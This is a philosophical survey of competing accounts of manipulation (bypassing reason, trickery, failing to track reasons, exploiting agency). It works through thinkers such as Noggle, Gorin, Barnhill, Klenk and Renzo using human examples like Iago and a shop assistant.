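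The other case, Lucrative Suicide, is a grimmer and better example. Jacques believes in God and has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit money when Jacques dies, finds the most powerful arguments against the existence of God and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has told no lies, stirred up no panic and exploited no cognitive bias, and Jacques's rational capacities worked perfectly given his beliefs and values.

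A defender can respond that Jacques should never have believed that life without God is worthless, or that he should not have let an abstract argument move him to something as drastic as suicide. This leads to Gorin's widest definition, on which our rational capacities are meant to guide us towards what there is good reason to do, whether or not we recognise those reasons. The political philosopher Claudia Mills takes a similar view when she says that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. James doesn't quite do that, since Jacques already took God's non-existence to be a good reason to kill himself. Gorin amends her account to include people who exploit a mistake the target is already making.

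However, the wider definition makes Ms. Jackson's case harder. Suppose the doctor is right that the treatment would not help her but would greatly help another patient. Then his choice of words leads her to the decision that the reasons support. A defender can still say that he subverted her reasoning, but only by judging how she reached the decision and ignoring whether it was right.

### Sound arguments in bad faith

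Mills remarks that manipulators treat reasons as causal levers. Gorin infers that manipulators will use good reasons whenever those work best. He gives two examples of people who do this, and he thinks the examples refute even the widest definition.

In Trust Me, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, making true claims that you can easily check, and criticising other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. In Global Warming, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she would lose if she made this the centre of her campaign. She consults pollsters, adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, argues persuasively for those positions and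 wins. Most of her voters oppose the environmental policies she then pushes through. Gorin allows us to suppose that her popular policies were also the right ones, so that people had good reason to vote for her platform.

These two may have manipulated people at every step, or they may only have planned to. Gorin says that each sound argument in Trust Me is an act of manipulation. He points out that if you read the man's journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. A defender of the bypass account can reply that the journal would reveal only a plan to subvert your reason with a lie. Buying a ladder can be part of a burglary without being a burglary itself, and in the same way the sensible advice was preparation for manipulation that never took place.

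To test this, suppose the man has to leave after one day, having given you a single piece of good advice. It would be strange to say that he manipulated you with it. After two months, though, you trust him and may have started telling him your secrets. He has already affected you, so it is not quite right to call the whole period preparation.

A defender needs another reply to the two-month version. By criticising liars, the man gives you the impression that he disapproves of lying, when he is planning to lie to you. You have been reasoning from misleading evidence from the start, like the voters in Election. Gorin would answer that you had good reason to trust the man, since every claim he made was true and, as things turned out, he never lied to you. That justifies your having relied on his advice, but it doesn't make your opinion of his character correct. So the defender has a decent reply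 if she accepts that giving people misleading evidence subverts their reason even when they reason well from it. On that view, Kant's borrower subverts the lender's reason, even though the lender also reasoned well.

She can say something similar about Green, who hid from voters what she most wanted to do in office. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk, who accepts Gorin's point, describes a politician whose insincerity has less to do with her plans. Her voters care about the environment, and they elect her after she gives them good arguments for protecting it, but she does not care about it at all. Had they known, they might not have voted for her. Klenk asks whether this fact could rescue the trickery account, but he thinks that defence is nearly circular. If the voters' mistake was to act on insincere influence, then manipulating people would mean getting them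 to break a rule against being manipulated.

Klenk's objection does not undermine the reply about Green. What a candidate will spend her term on matters to voters whether or not anyone is manipulating them, so it is not circular to say that they lacked a relevant fact. The voters in Klenk's example may lack one too, since a politician who doesn't care about a policy is more likely to drop it under pressure. If it were certain that she would keep every promise, it would be much less clear that she had manipulated anyone, because finding out what the public wants and providing it is a large part of what elections are meant to make politicians do.

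So these cases do less damage to the bypass account than Gorin thinks. When the influencer hides something that matters to the decision, a defender can point to it, and when he doesn't, he seems less like a manipulator. But these replies change the account. Suppose a philosophy lecturer sincerely gives Jacques the same arguments about God that James gave him, with no idea what Jacques will do. Jacques reasons the same way and dies. If James manipulated him and the lecturer did not, the difference isn't in Jacques's reasoning. A defender can find it in James's intention that Jacques act on a mistake, and Gorin does include an intention in his first statement of the dominant view. But the bypass account was attractive partly because it seemed to explain manipulation by what happens to the target's reason, and it now needs the influencer's intentions to tell manipulation from honest argument.

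### Hostile to reason without going around it

Even after all these counterexamples, manipulation seems to have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a hostile relationship with reason". Several philosophers have tried to explain this hostility without claiming that manipulators bypass reason. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. This account does not make the worried friend a manipulator, because the friend's shaking voice helps Tonya take the danger seriously. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators turn their targets' responsiveness to reasons against them, and that a target may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

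Renzo's second possibility helps with Ms. Jackson's case. Suppose again that the treatment would do her no good. She still turned it down because of how the doctor worded a statistic, and the wording is not a reason to refuse treatment. Renzo can therefore say that the doctor manipulated her into the right decision. He can say the same of the congregation that gives money to a hospital out of terror.

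The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all such views face a difficulty because there are many notions of reason. Ms. Jackson's own values give her good reason to demand the treatment, but the other patient's needs may give her a moral reason to give it up. If manipulation means interfering with someone's response to her reasons, we have to know which reasons those are before we can tell whether the doctor interfered.

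We may be able to recognise the hostility without settling this. Dr. Rasmussin mentioned the 10 per cent because he expected Ms. Jackson to decide the other way if left to her own thinking, and he didn't want her thinking to settle the matter. The friend who warns Tonya about unpaid wages would be glad if she checked the story with a former employee. Irving can also ask himself, before he speaks, whether he wants the other person's own thinking to settle the matter. He could hardly apply a theory about the function of rational capacities in that way.

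The man in Trust Me still doesn't fit the view that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. For two months he wants you to reason as well as possible, because good reasoning will lead you to trust him, and he would welcome your checking what he tells you. His advice is sound and you are right to take it, so if the advice itself is manipulative, that must be because of why he gives it. Gorin's own account of manipulation starts from this idea.

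## Is manipulation a kind of trickery?

Manipulation can involve lying, as when the man in Trust Me spent two months preparing a lie, but it doesn't have to. A guilt trip need not contain a false statement, and a man who sulks until he gets his way may be hiding nothing. These examples count against the view of the political theorist Robert Goodin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated lying as the model for manipulation in 1980, when he argued that manipulation is inherently deceptive.

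Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) kept the comparison with lying but extended it beyond belief, since he thought that people can also go astray in what they want and feel. He wanted a single account to cover eight cases. In one, a swindler pretends to be a police officer and persuades a woman to withdraw her savings. Two others involve no lie. In one of them, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he could turn the stones into bread. The other is the story that B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

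### Belief, desire and emotion

Noggle compares the manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers, each with an ideal setting: belief, desire and emotion. He says that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Since hardly anyone has ideal beliefs or feelings, he adds that the manipulator tries to make them fall *further* short.

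Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to what they are deciding. The second requirement means that someone can manipulate others using only true statements. For example, a charity might describe its good work accurately but leave out that most donations pay for salaries and overheads.

A desire meets its ideal when it matches what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Satan only has to make Christ's desire to eat stronger than his desire to keep fasting, and doesn't need to change any of his beliefs. Skinner's students gave him an urge to stand by the door but no reason to do so.

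Emotions have more complicated ideals. An emotion should rest on true beliefs and suit the situation. Noggle imagines that Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her. Emotions also direct attention, an idea Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, and they should direct it to whatever matters most. In another example, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping she will be too anxious to argue. Her anxiety is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with which family to visit.

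Noggle explains sulking in the same way. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. Hansel chose last time, but he sulks anyway. He is trying to make Gretel give his wishes more weight than he thinks they deserve, not to inform her of them, since she already knows what he wants.

### Iago's methods

One of Noggle's examples is Shakespeare's *Othello*. The general Othello trusts his officer Iago, who secretly wants to ruin him. Iago convinces him that his wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with another officer, Cassio, and Othello kills her.

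Iago works on all the parts of Othello's mind that Noggle describes. He gives Othello a false belief about Desdemona. Noggle says that Iago does this without lying outright, which isn't quite true, since Iago claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with her handkerchief. But Iago often only hints and hesitates, and he gets Othello to brood on things he would normally have ignored. Cassio really does end up with the handkerchief, because Iago planted it, so Othello is attending to a true fact that shows nothing about his wife. The jealousy Iago stirs up does not fit the situation, because Desdemona is faithful, and Othello's murderous rage would have been excessive even if she had not been.

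A friend who knew of a real affair might also have made Othello jealous, perhaps with the same hesitations. Noggle would not call this friend a manipulator. He thinks any technique can be manipulative or innocent, depending on which way the influencer means to move the other person. If someone describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". He also applies the term to a therapist's use of conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment.

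Here the trickery account does better than the bypass account. The friend who warns Tonya in a shaking voice about unpaid wages isn't manipulating her, because the friend wants her to be only as worried as the facts justify. Irving's guilt trip is manipulative if he wants Tonya to feel more guilt than he thinks she should. Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* illustrates the difference with two stories about a father, Mike, and his daughter, Janice. In the first, Mike thinks Janice's holiday in Brazil is too expensive and manipulates her into cancelling it by saying that her parents will be sick with fear. In the second, Janice has embezzled money, and Mike makes her feel guilty until she returns it, which isn't manipulation.

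The trickery account has more trouble with nagging and emotional blackmail. If Irving truthfully says he will end the friendship, Tonya may believe him, weigh the threat correctly and give in without any faulty belief or feeling.

### Bad reasons and bad feelings

Vance Kasten, writing about teaching in 1980, described the trick differently. He held that a manipulator misleads people so that what they do differs in kind from what they intend to do. This fits Janice's cancelled holiday well, since she thinks she is sparing her parents from fear but is really giving in to her father's views about money. It fits temptation less well, because Christ would have known exactly what he was doing if he had eaten the bread.

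Mills's view that manipulators knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones agrees with Noggle's account on most manipulation of belief. But Noggle points out that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all, which is part of why they are so frustrating to deal with. Skinner's students made no argument for the hallway. A house-seller who bakes cookies before a viewing, another of Barnhill's examples, doesn't make an argument either. The buyers like the house more because it smells good, though few would consider the smell a reason to buy it.

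Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account and narrows it. In her 2014 definition, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or likely not to be in the present context. In her draft, she explains that she added "directly" because a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her agreeable has drugged her, which seems different from manipulating her.

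The clause about self-interest comes from a fictional case in which an adviser wants a president to invade another country. He truthfully tells the president that the invasion will help him win re-election. The adviser knows that the president's motive and lack of guilt are both shameful. Barnhill thinks the adviser still persuades rather than manipulates him, because strengthening someone's self-interest usually serves that person. She includes the word "typically" to handle a different case, in which a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. This is good for the patient, but giving in to flirtation usually isn't in people's interest, so Barnhill can still say that the nurse manipulates him.

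Her clause seems right about the president but wrong about some other appeals to selfishness. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to stop visiting her sick brother. He aggravates her irritation about the bus fares until she can think of nothing else, and she stops going. If her brother was a burden and she is better off without the visits, Irving's influence may be in her interest both typically and on this occasion, but it looks just as manipulative as making her feel too guilty. Irving probably differs from the adviser because the adviser told the president something relevant to a goal he already had, whereas Irving distorted the importance of something Tonya already knew. Noggle's ideal of attention covers this without any clause about self-interest.

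Barnhill also excludes lying and intimidation from manipulation, but admits she has no principled way of doing so. If a lie is the most obvious way of leading someone astray, as Noggle thinks, no exclusion is needed.

### Whose ideals count?

Reasonable people disagree about which feelings suit a situation. One person might think a cancelled picnic calls for annoyance, and another only for regret. So if manipulating Peter means moving him away from the ideal, we need to know whose view of the ideal counts. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's standard and the influencer's, and he chooses the influencer's. On his view, Paul manipulates Peter by making him angry if Paul himself thinks that anger would be out of place.

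Noggle gives two arguments for this choice. The first is that lying works the same way, because someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it is true. The second is that influencers can always apply the standard. Paul may not know what Peter considers appropriate, but he knows what he himself considers appropriate, and it makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they can't tell when they are doing it.

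Manipulation is even harder for onlookers to identify. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith manipulated Jones, they would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones already was, how angry he thought Jones ought to be, and what effect he expected his words to have. Noggle accepts this and concludes that we should encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of setting up a system of blame and punishment.

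Noggle's choice also leads him to conclude that a racist who stirs up racial fear because he believes in the danger is not manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. He says the same of a child who sulks because he really thinks his wishes matter more than other people's, and of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements. Noggle doesn't excuse them, and he remarks that a sincere racist may be worse than one who is only pretending.

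Jason Hanna defends an objective standard, on which the sincere racist can be a manipulator because the fears he spreads are unwarranted. But Werner points out that on a purely objective standard, one person could manipulate another by moving him towards an attitude that both of them, after serious reflection, consider ideal. If the standard is instead the target's own, a guilt trip could not count as manipulating someone who wrongly believes that she should feel guilty about everything, since it would only bring her closer to her own ideal.

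Werner thinks that the influencer's standard fails too. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that fear and unthinking obedience are ideal for her. Werner's other example is Egon, who thinks other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve him. Egon lies, flatters and plays on people's feelings, but by his own standard he never leads anyone astray. Barnhill has a similar character, Maria, who has no opinion about what is ideal for other people. By this standard, the more self-centred an influencer is, the harder it is to call him a manipulator, although most people would expect the opposite.

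Noggle can answer part of this with Werner's own distinction between the general ideals and their application to a particular case. Noggle says that the general ideals belong to rational agents as such, who aim to have true beliefs and to reason from relevant facts. He could say that these ideals are the same for everyone, and that only their application depends on the influencer's opinion. Egon would then manipulate people whenever he tells them something he knows to be false, because a belief's usefulness to Egon has no bearing on whether it is ideal. The principal would manipulate the student when he tries to stop her from thinking, unless he believes that she isn't a rational agent at all. The sincere racist and the sulking child would still not be manipulating anyone, because they are wrong only about what is dangerous or how much someone's wishes matter.

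This reply seems to save most of the trickery account, but it does not help much with self-deception. If Irving has talked himself into thinking that Tonya really ought to feel terrible about leaving, the account implies that his guilt trip is not manipulative, even if he came to believe this by not looking too closely at his own motives.

Werner also doubts that the influencer's standard can guide people who want to avoid manipulating others. Suppose Irving asks himself how sad Tonya should be about leaving her friends. He could imagine himself in her place with his own values, but he is a homebody and she isn't. If he imagined having all her values instead, he would be using her standard and not his own. Werner says that under Noggle's account, Irving must both stand by his own ideals and judge what is good for Tonya, but Noggle doesn't explain how to combine the two. This is a difficulty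 for judging feelings. It matters much less when Irving is about to exaggerate rents abroad, because he can know the figure is false without knowing anything about Tonya's values.

In 2018, Noggle suggested using the influencer's standard to judge individuals and an objective one to decide public policy, such as whether hospitals should use nudges. Werner objects that nothing systematic connects the two standards. But we already judge false statements in two ways, which are connected because both concern the truth. A newspaper can correct an error without deciding whether the reporter lied. Similarly, a hospital could ask whether a leaflet frightens patients more than the risks justify without deciding whether its author meant it to.

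### Does a manipulator have to aim at a fault?

Klenk argues that the trickery account misdescribes what manipulators want. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students will notice it wants them to eat better. If the students end up choosing it for no good reason, that is a side effect. Klenk thinks manipulators want to get people to act in a certain way, not to make them violate norms, and he bases his own theory on what manipulators fail to care about.

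Taken strictly, this objection would also apply to liars. The swindler who poses as a police officer wants the woman's money, and the falsity of her belief doesn't appeal to him. He still tries to give her a belief he knows is false, because that is how he will get the money. "Aiming at a faulty state" can mean aiming at a state one regards as faulty, whether or not the fault makes it attractive. In this sense, Irving aims at Tonya's excessive guilt, because it will keep her at home.

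One of Werner's cases seems to count against this looser reading. One day the racist principal, out of professional habit, is helpful and informative to the student, although he still thinks she should stay uneducated. By his own standards he is leading her astray, so he seems to manipulate her by treating her decently. Werner considers cases like this the strongest evidence against Noggle's choice of standard. But the principal knows that what he teaches her is true. He thinks it is bad for her to know it, which is different from thinking that her new beliefs fall short of the ideals for belief. If he also praises her work while thinking it poor, Noggle does have to call the praise manipulative even if she deserves it. That is odd, but no odder than calling someone a liar when he has told the truth by accident.

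The cafeteria manager is harder to classify. If he thinks students pay too little attention to their health, then by Noggle's standard he may only be drawing their attention to something relevant. Klenk counts him as a manipulator, but intuitions about this case are too divided to provide much evidence either way.

Klenk has a stronger example, in which a politician makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents because he expects their anger to win him votes. Their anger is entirely reasonable. Barnhill distinguishes manipulating a person, which means getting her to respond badly, from manipulating a situation so that the response she ought to have is the one the manipulator wants. Her example of the second is a parent who asks the children, in front of a reluctant partner, whether they would like to go camping. The partner then has a good reason to agree. The politician seems to do the same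 on a larger scale. But Barnhill admits that she has no single account of both kinds, so the distinction protects the trickery account only by narrowing what it covers.

Some people may also manipulate others without consciously aiming at anything faulty. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan would sincerely deny it. Noggle could say that she unconsciously intends the guilt. If she doesn't intend it even unconsciously, his account implies that she isn't acting manipulatively.

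Manipulation for the target's own good raises a separate difficulty. In Gorin's case of the severely depressed patient, the doctor's choice of words brings her desires into line with her own considered views, as desires ideally should be, yet Gorin still counts it as manipulation. Noggle would presumably compare this to the therapist who uses conditioning, and deny that it is manipulation. He allows for benevolent manipulation only where the influencer puts someone into a faulty state as a step towards a better one. Terrifying a smoker with invented statistics until he quits might be an example. Noggle thinks there is always some reason against this kind of manipulation, though it may sometimes be justified.

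However, the doctor in Gorin's example moves one lever, the patient's desire, towards its ideal and another, her attention, away from its ideal. The patient ends up wanting the right treatment, but she wants it because of the doctor's choice of words, which is irrelevant to the decision. Noggle could agree with Gorin that the doctor manipulates her if moving any one lever the wrong way is enough. But then he would also have to count many kind and harmless influences as manipulation, such as cheering someone up with music before she fills in a form she has been avoiding. His 1996 paper gives no rule for cases where the levers move in opposite directions.

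### Manipulation as inducing mistakes

Noggle defends the Mistake Account in his 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, and discusses its main elements again in a forthcoming article, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On this account, manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. In the cases above, the mistake is adopting a faulty mental state, such as Othello's belief about Desdemona or Jill's misplaced anxiety. Noggle treats giving in to pressure as a different kind of mistake, a failure to act on one's better judgment.

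Describing manipulation in terms of mistakes does not by itself settle whose ideals count. Werner noticed this about an earlier version of the account, which Noggle presented as an extension of his 1996 view. Suppose Paul makes Peter angry with Mary, thinking that Peter has no reason to be, but Mary had in fact cancelled the picnic out of spite. Peter's anger is then not a mistake in the ordinary sense. Given Barnhill's distinction between trying to manipulate someone and succeeding, it is natural to say that Paul acted manipulatively but failed to manipulate Peter.

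The two versions also differ on why manipulation is wrong. In 1996, Noggle said that it is wrong to try to make people fall short of these ideals because rational and moral agents aim to reach them, and someone who sets out to thwart that aim degrades those agents. On the newer account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The encyclopedia suggests that this may not do justice to people's experience of manipulation as a violation, and it cites Shlomo Cohen for the more general doubt that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

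Suppose Tonya turns down a job because she misread the salary. Now suppose she turns it down because Irving told her the wrong salary. She makes the same mistake with the same consequences, but only in the second case will she feel that someone has wronged her. A defender of the trickery account can reply that an avalanche and a murderer may cause equally bad deaths, and that murder is still wrong largely because death is bad. Similarly, the badness of mistakes could explain why it is wrong to cause them deliberately.

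The reply works best when the mistake is serious. If Irving tricks Tonya into going to a slightly worse restaurant, the mistake does her very little harm, but she may be furious when she finds out, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the food. Noggle's earlier explanation fits her anger better, because Irving worked against her attempt to get things right, just as much over dinner as over the job. But if she resents that he didn't care whether she had good reasons, she could resent it just as much when he influences her without leading her into a mistake.

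## Is manipulation influence that disregards the target's reasons?

Someone who doesn't care whether Tonya has good reasons may still give her some, if good reasons happen to work. Suppose she is buying a suitcase for her move abroad. The shop assistant truthfully tells her that it has a ten-year guarantee. The manufacturer honours the guarantee in the country she is moving to, so this is a good reason to buy the suitcase, and she does. But the assistant tells every customer about the guarantee because he has noticed that doing so sells suitcases, and he has never wondered whether the guarantee is any use to them.

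On Noggle's trickery account, the assistant seems not to have manipulated Tonya, since he only drew her attention to something true and relevant. Some philosophers think manipulation lies in how an influencer treats the other person's reasons, and they disagree about whether people like the assistant manipulate others.

### Failing to track reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gorin's 2018 definition of manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". A working thermometer tracks the temperature because it would have shown a different figure on a colder day. One stuck at 20 degrees will be right on some days, but only by luck. Similarly, in the working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin calls it "normative luck" when a manipulator gets someone to do what she has good reason to do.

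Gorin describes three ways in which influence can fail to track reasons. In unreasonable manipulation, the influencer doesn't believe the target has any good reason to do what he wants, as when a swindler asks for her savings. In non-paternalistic reasonable manipulation, he believes she has good reasons, but they don't motivate him. The man in Trust Me and the shop assistant are examples. In paternalistic manipulation, her reasons do motivate him, but his method has no connection to them, and he picks it simply because it will work.

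Gorin's story about Mildred fits the paternalistic kind. Mildred has dementia and probably an infection, but she won't go to hospital. Her son Nathaniel waits until she mistakes him for her dead husband, then pretends to be his father and asks her to go. He wants her to go because the infection might kill her, but she goes because she thinks her husband asked.

Gorin contrasts this with good-faith rational persuasion. If someone realises halfway through an argument that it is unsound, she will usually stop, even if her listener seems to agree. She wants him to accept the conclusion, but she also thinks it is good for him to have true beliefs and reason well. The assistant would have no such motive for stopping if he learned that the guarantee didn't apply abroad.

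Gorin concludes that manipulation is pro tanto wrong unless the target is "relevantly and decisively" unresponsive to reasons and has good reason to do what the influencer wants. He makes an exception for people who can't respond to reasons because a ban on all influence that fails to track reasons would forbid tricking a severely drunk man into handing over his gun. The target must also have good reason to comply, because otherwise the principle would let a doctor manipulate a cognitively impaired patient into a dangerous and nearly useless procedure. The unresponsiveness must be relevant and decisive because a weaker condition would let someone get a loan today by triggering a depressed friend's compulsion, even though he could ask for it tomorrow.

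Gorin admits that he hasn't explained what "decisively" means or given a general account of tracking. Nathaniel may well fall under the exception, but the assistant doesn't, because Tonya responds to reasons. Gorin therefore has to say that there is something wrong with telling her about a useful guarantee for the sake of a sale.

### Careless influence

Under the definition in Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), one person aims to manipulate another if and only if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

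The second condition concerns the choice of method. Parents and cafeteria managers may care a great deal whether people have reason to make the choices they are being steered towards, but on Klenk's view they still manipulate if they choose the method only because it works. A car salesman who has found exactly the right car for a customer manipulates her if he sells it by telling her to imagine her colleagues' faces.

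Klenk objects to a view he associates with Gorin, on which people manipulate when they don't care whether the change they bring about is reasonable for the target. He thinks this view would count all influence as manipulative unless it is altruistic or mutually beneficial. His counterexample is a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine, and who need not care about the aims of everyone who reads it. This is a good objection to Gorin's categories as worded, since the marketer may not care about any patient's reasons for taking the medicine. It matters less to Gorin's description of persuasion, which allows the persuader to want something for herself as long as she also wants her listeners to reason well.

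Klenk compares the manipulator to a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Noggle's manipulator is more like a liar, who needs an opinion about the truth to lead people away from it. The shop assistant has no opinion about whether the guarantee is useful to Tonya, so he is a manipulator by Klenk's definition.

### Turning agency against itself

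Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition requires more. He describes manipulation as "intentionally exploiting our capacity to exercise our practical agency", so that our own efforts to respond to our reasons go wrong. Practical agency is roughly the ability to decide what to do based on reasons, and to do it. Renzo's definition covers getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as supporting an anti-discrimination policy only because it will impress the boss.

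Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, illustrates this with a case called Bomb. Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. She reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill him. Renzo uses Derek Parfit's distinction between actual reasons and apparent reasons, which are roughly the reasons a person would have if her beliefs were true. Al makes Bianca's apparent reasons differ from her actual ones, so trying harder to do the right thing makes her more certain to do the wrong one. If he had drugged her or hit her on the head, he would have disabled her agency without manipulating her.

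In one variation, an optical illusion misleads Bianca. In another, Al honestly makes the same mistake and passes it on to her. Renzo is willing to grant that she is equally responsible in all three cases. But he argues that when Al manipulates her, Al owes it to her to bear the harm her mistake causes, so if Clint can save himself by killing either of them, he should kill Al. This kind of debt helps explain why Tonya would feel wronged if Irving told her the wrong salary, but not if she misread it herself, since no one would then owe her anything.

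Renzo also uses this account to argue that manipulation breaks Kant's rule against using people merely as means. Al does more than use Bianca as a tool, because he makes her deliberation part of his plan and so uses for his own ends the capacity that Kant tells us to respect.

On Renzo's definition, the shop assistant is not a manipulator, because Tonya understands what she is buying and buys it for a good reason. He is not one on Jason Hanna's definition either, which requires non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Hearing about the guarantee improved Tonya's deliberation.

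### Would he still say it?

Gorin's and Klenk's accounts suggest testing whether the assistant would still have mentioned the guarantee if it gave Tonya no reason to buy the suitcase. He would have, so he fails. A colleague who first asks where each customer is going, and drops the subject if the guarantee doesn't apply there, passes even if she works on commission. In another of Gorin's cases, Carlos has had a worrying performance review and tells his boss, Lucinda, that her restructuring of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said it even if he thought her work incompetent.

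As it stands, the test is too easy to pass when the target is careful. If Tonya ignored everything irrelevant, the assistant wouldn't mention a useless guarantee to her, because it wouldn't work. He would pass the test while being just as careless. Klenk sees a version of this problem. He imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*, only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons, so the test implies that nobody could manipulate Spock, which Klenk finds implausible.

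He responds by adding a condition that the chosen method would have revealed reasons. But a proof sent to Spock meets that condition too, so the account still implies that Spock can't be manipulated. The condition also seems to make a sincere teacher a manipulator if their explanation turns out to be muddled. It would be better to hold the effect fixed and ask whether the assistant would still mention the guarantee if the guarantee were no reason for Tonya but would sell the suitcase just as well.

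Klenk suggests asking whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would still have chosen its reminders if the reminders had not revealed reasons for being mindful. He writes that the reminders are manipulative if the answer is "no". By his own definition, they are manipulative if the answer is "yes", because manipulative designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

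People can ask themselves this question before they speak, although they may answer it in their own favor. Onlookers can rarely answer it from a single remark, but they can notice whether the assistant gives the same speech to customers for whom the guarantee is worthless. Shops and app designers make the same choice many times, so they leave more evidence than Irving does.

But it is hard to believe that the assistant manipulated Tonya, even though he fails the test. If she found out why he mentioned the guarantee, she might trust his next recommendation less, but she would have little reason to regret the purchase. Lucinda has more to complain about, because part of what she values in a compliment is that the speaker means it as one. Carelessness about reasons seems to be a fault in the influencer, showing what he would be willing to do. Whether he has manipulated someone also depends on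 what she responded to. Klenk leaves room for this, since he defines manipulative action and says he hasn't explained what it is to be manipulated.

### Which reasons?

Anyone who defines manipulation in terms of reasons has to decide which reasons count. In Barnhill's example, an adviser tells a president that an invasion will help him win re-election. The president has a prudential reason to invade, one based on his own interests, but strong moral reasons not to. If moral reasons count, the adviser is getting him to respond badly to his reasons, which is manipulation on Renzo's definition. If only the president's own interests and goals count, the adviser has merely informed him.

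A person's own reasons can also conflict with objective reasons, which she has regardless of what she believes or values. Once his cousin's arguments have convinced Jacques that there is no God, he has no reason to go on living, judged by his own beliefs and values, though most people would say that he has plenty. Renzo's distinction between actual and apparent reasons doesn't settle whether Jacques's actual reasons are his own or the objective ones. When Renzo describes how a manipulator can induce a moral mistake, he mentions both the target's "own moral goals" and "the values that should guide her conduct", which differ in Jacques's case.

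Klenk describes a case in which they conflict the other way. The evidence supports one candidate, but all the information Bart can take in, given whom he trusts, supports the other. Kelly gets him to vote for the better candidate by appealing to his firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office. Klenk isn't sure whether this is manipulation. The candidate's association with donkeys is a reason by Bart's lights but not objectively, so Klenk's own definition gives no answer until he specifies which reasons matter.

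Gorin avoids some of this by relying on what the influencer *thinks* the target has reason to do. The influencer can then apply the standard himself, but it becomes harder to classify someone with warped ideas about other people's reasons, like Werner's racist school principal, as a manipulator. Klenk's approach works better for most everyday manipulators, because someone who cares about none of the target's reasons is careless on every reading. The difficulty remains for people like the adviser, who care about some of the target's reasons and ignore others. One option is to count only the reasons that bear on the question the target is trying to answer. Tonya wants to know which suitcase will last, so reasons that bear on durability count. The president is thinking only about the election, so this option supports Barnhill's verdict that the adviser persuades him, but it gives too little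 weight to the fact that the adviser encourages him to think about nothing else.

### How much ordinary talk is careless?

Klenk accepts that a great deal of buying and selling is manipulative on his account. He replies that manipulation isn't always bad, so a broad definition does no harm. In his sense, a picture or a show of emotion can also reveal reasons without formal argument, if it makes someone more likely to recognise them and act on them. So on his account, the friend whose voice shakes when she warns Tonya about unpaid wages isn't manipulating her.

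Defining manipulation as influence that disregards the target's reasons seems to cover many people who aren't manipulating anyone. A nurse who hums to a delirious patient, an applicant who wears a good suit and a host who puts on music to get her guests dancing all choose a method because it works, whether or not it gives the other person a reason. Even a plain offer might count as manipulation. Someone who offers 200 euros for a bicycle gives the owner a reason to sell, but he might be just as happy with an offer that worked without giving her one.

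Klenk uses context to separate the bad cases from the innocent ones. He says manipulation is wrong where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. Parents may manipulate a toddler, but they have less excuse as the child grows up. That is sensible moral advice. But if "manipulation" covers the humming nurse, the distinction between bad and innocent cases depends mostly on the norms, and Klenk says little about which situations call for persuasion.

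Renzo's definition handles these cases better because it refers to a person's *efforts* to respond to her reasons. The delirious patient isn't trying to decide anything, and the guests aren't weighing up whether to dance. The bicycle's owner is trying to decide, and the offer gives her something real to consider.

### Manipulating people for their own good

Renzo's Kantian argument seems weaker when the manipulator serves the target's ends. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave her abusive partner, and Irving stops her from going back by telling her, falsely, that the man has moved in with someone else. This still fits Renzo's definition, since she does what she has reason to do, but for a wrong reason. But it is less obvious that Irving uses her agency for his own ends.

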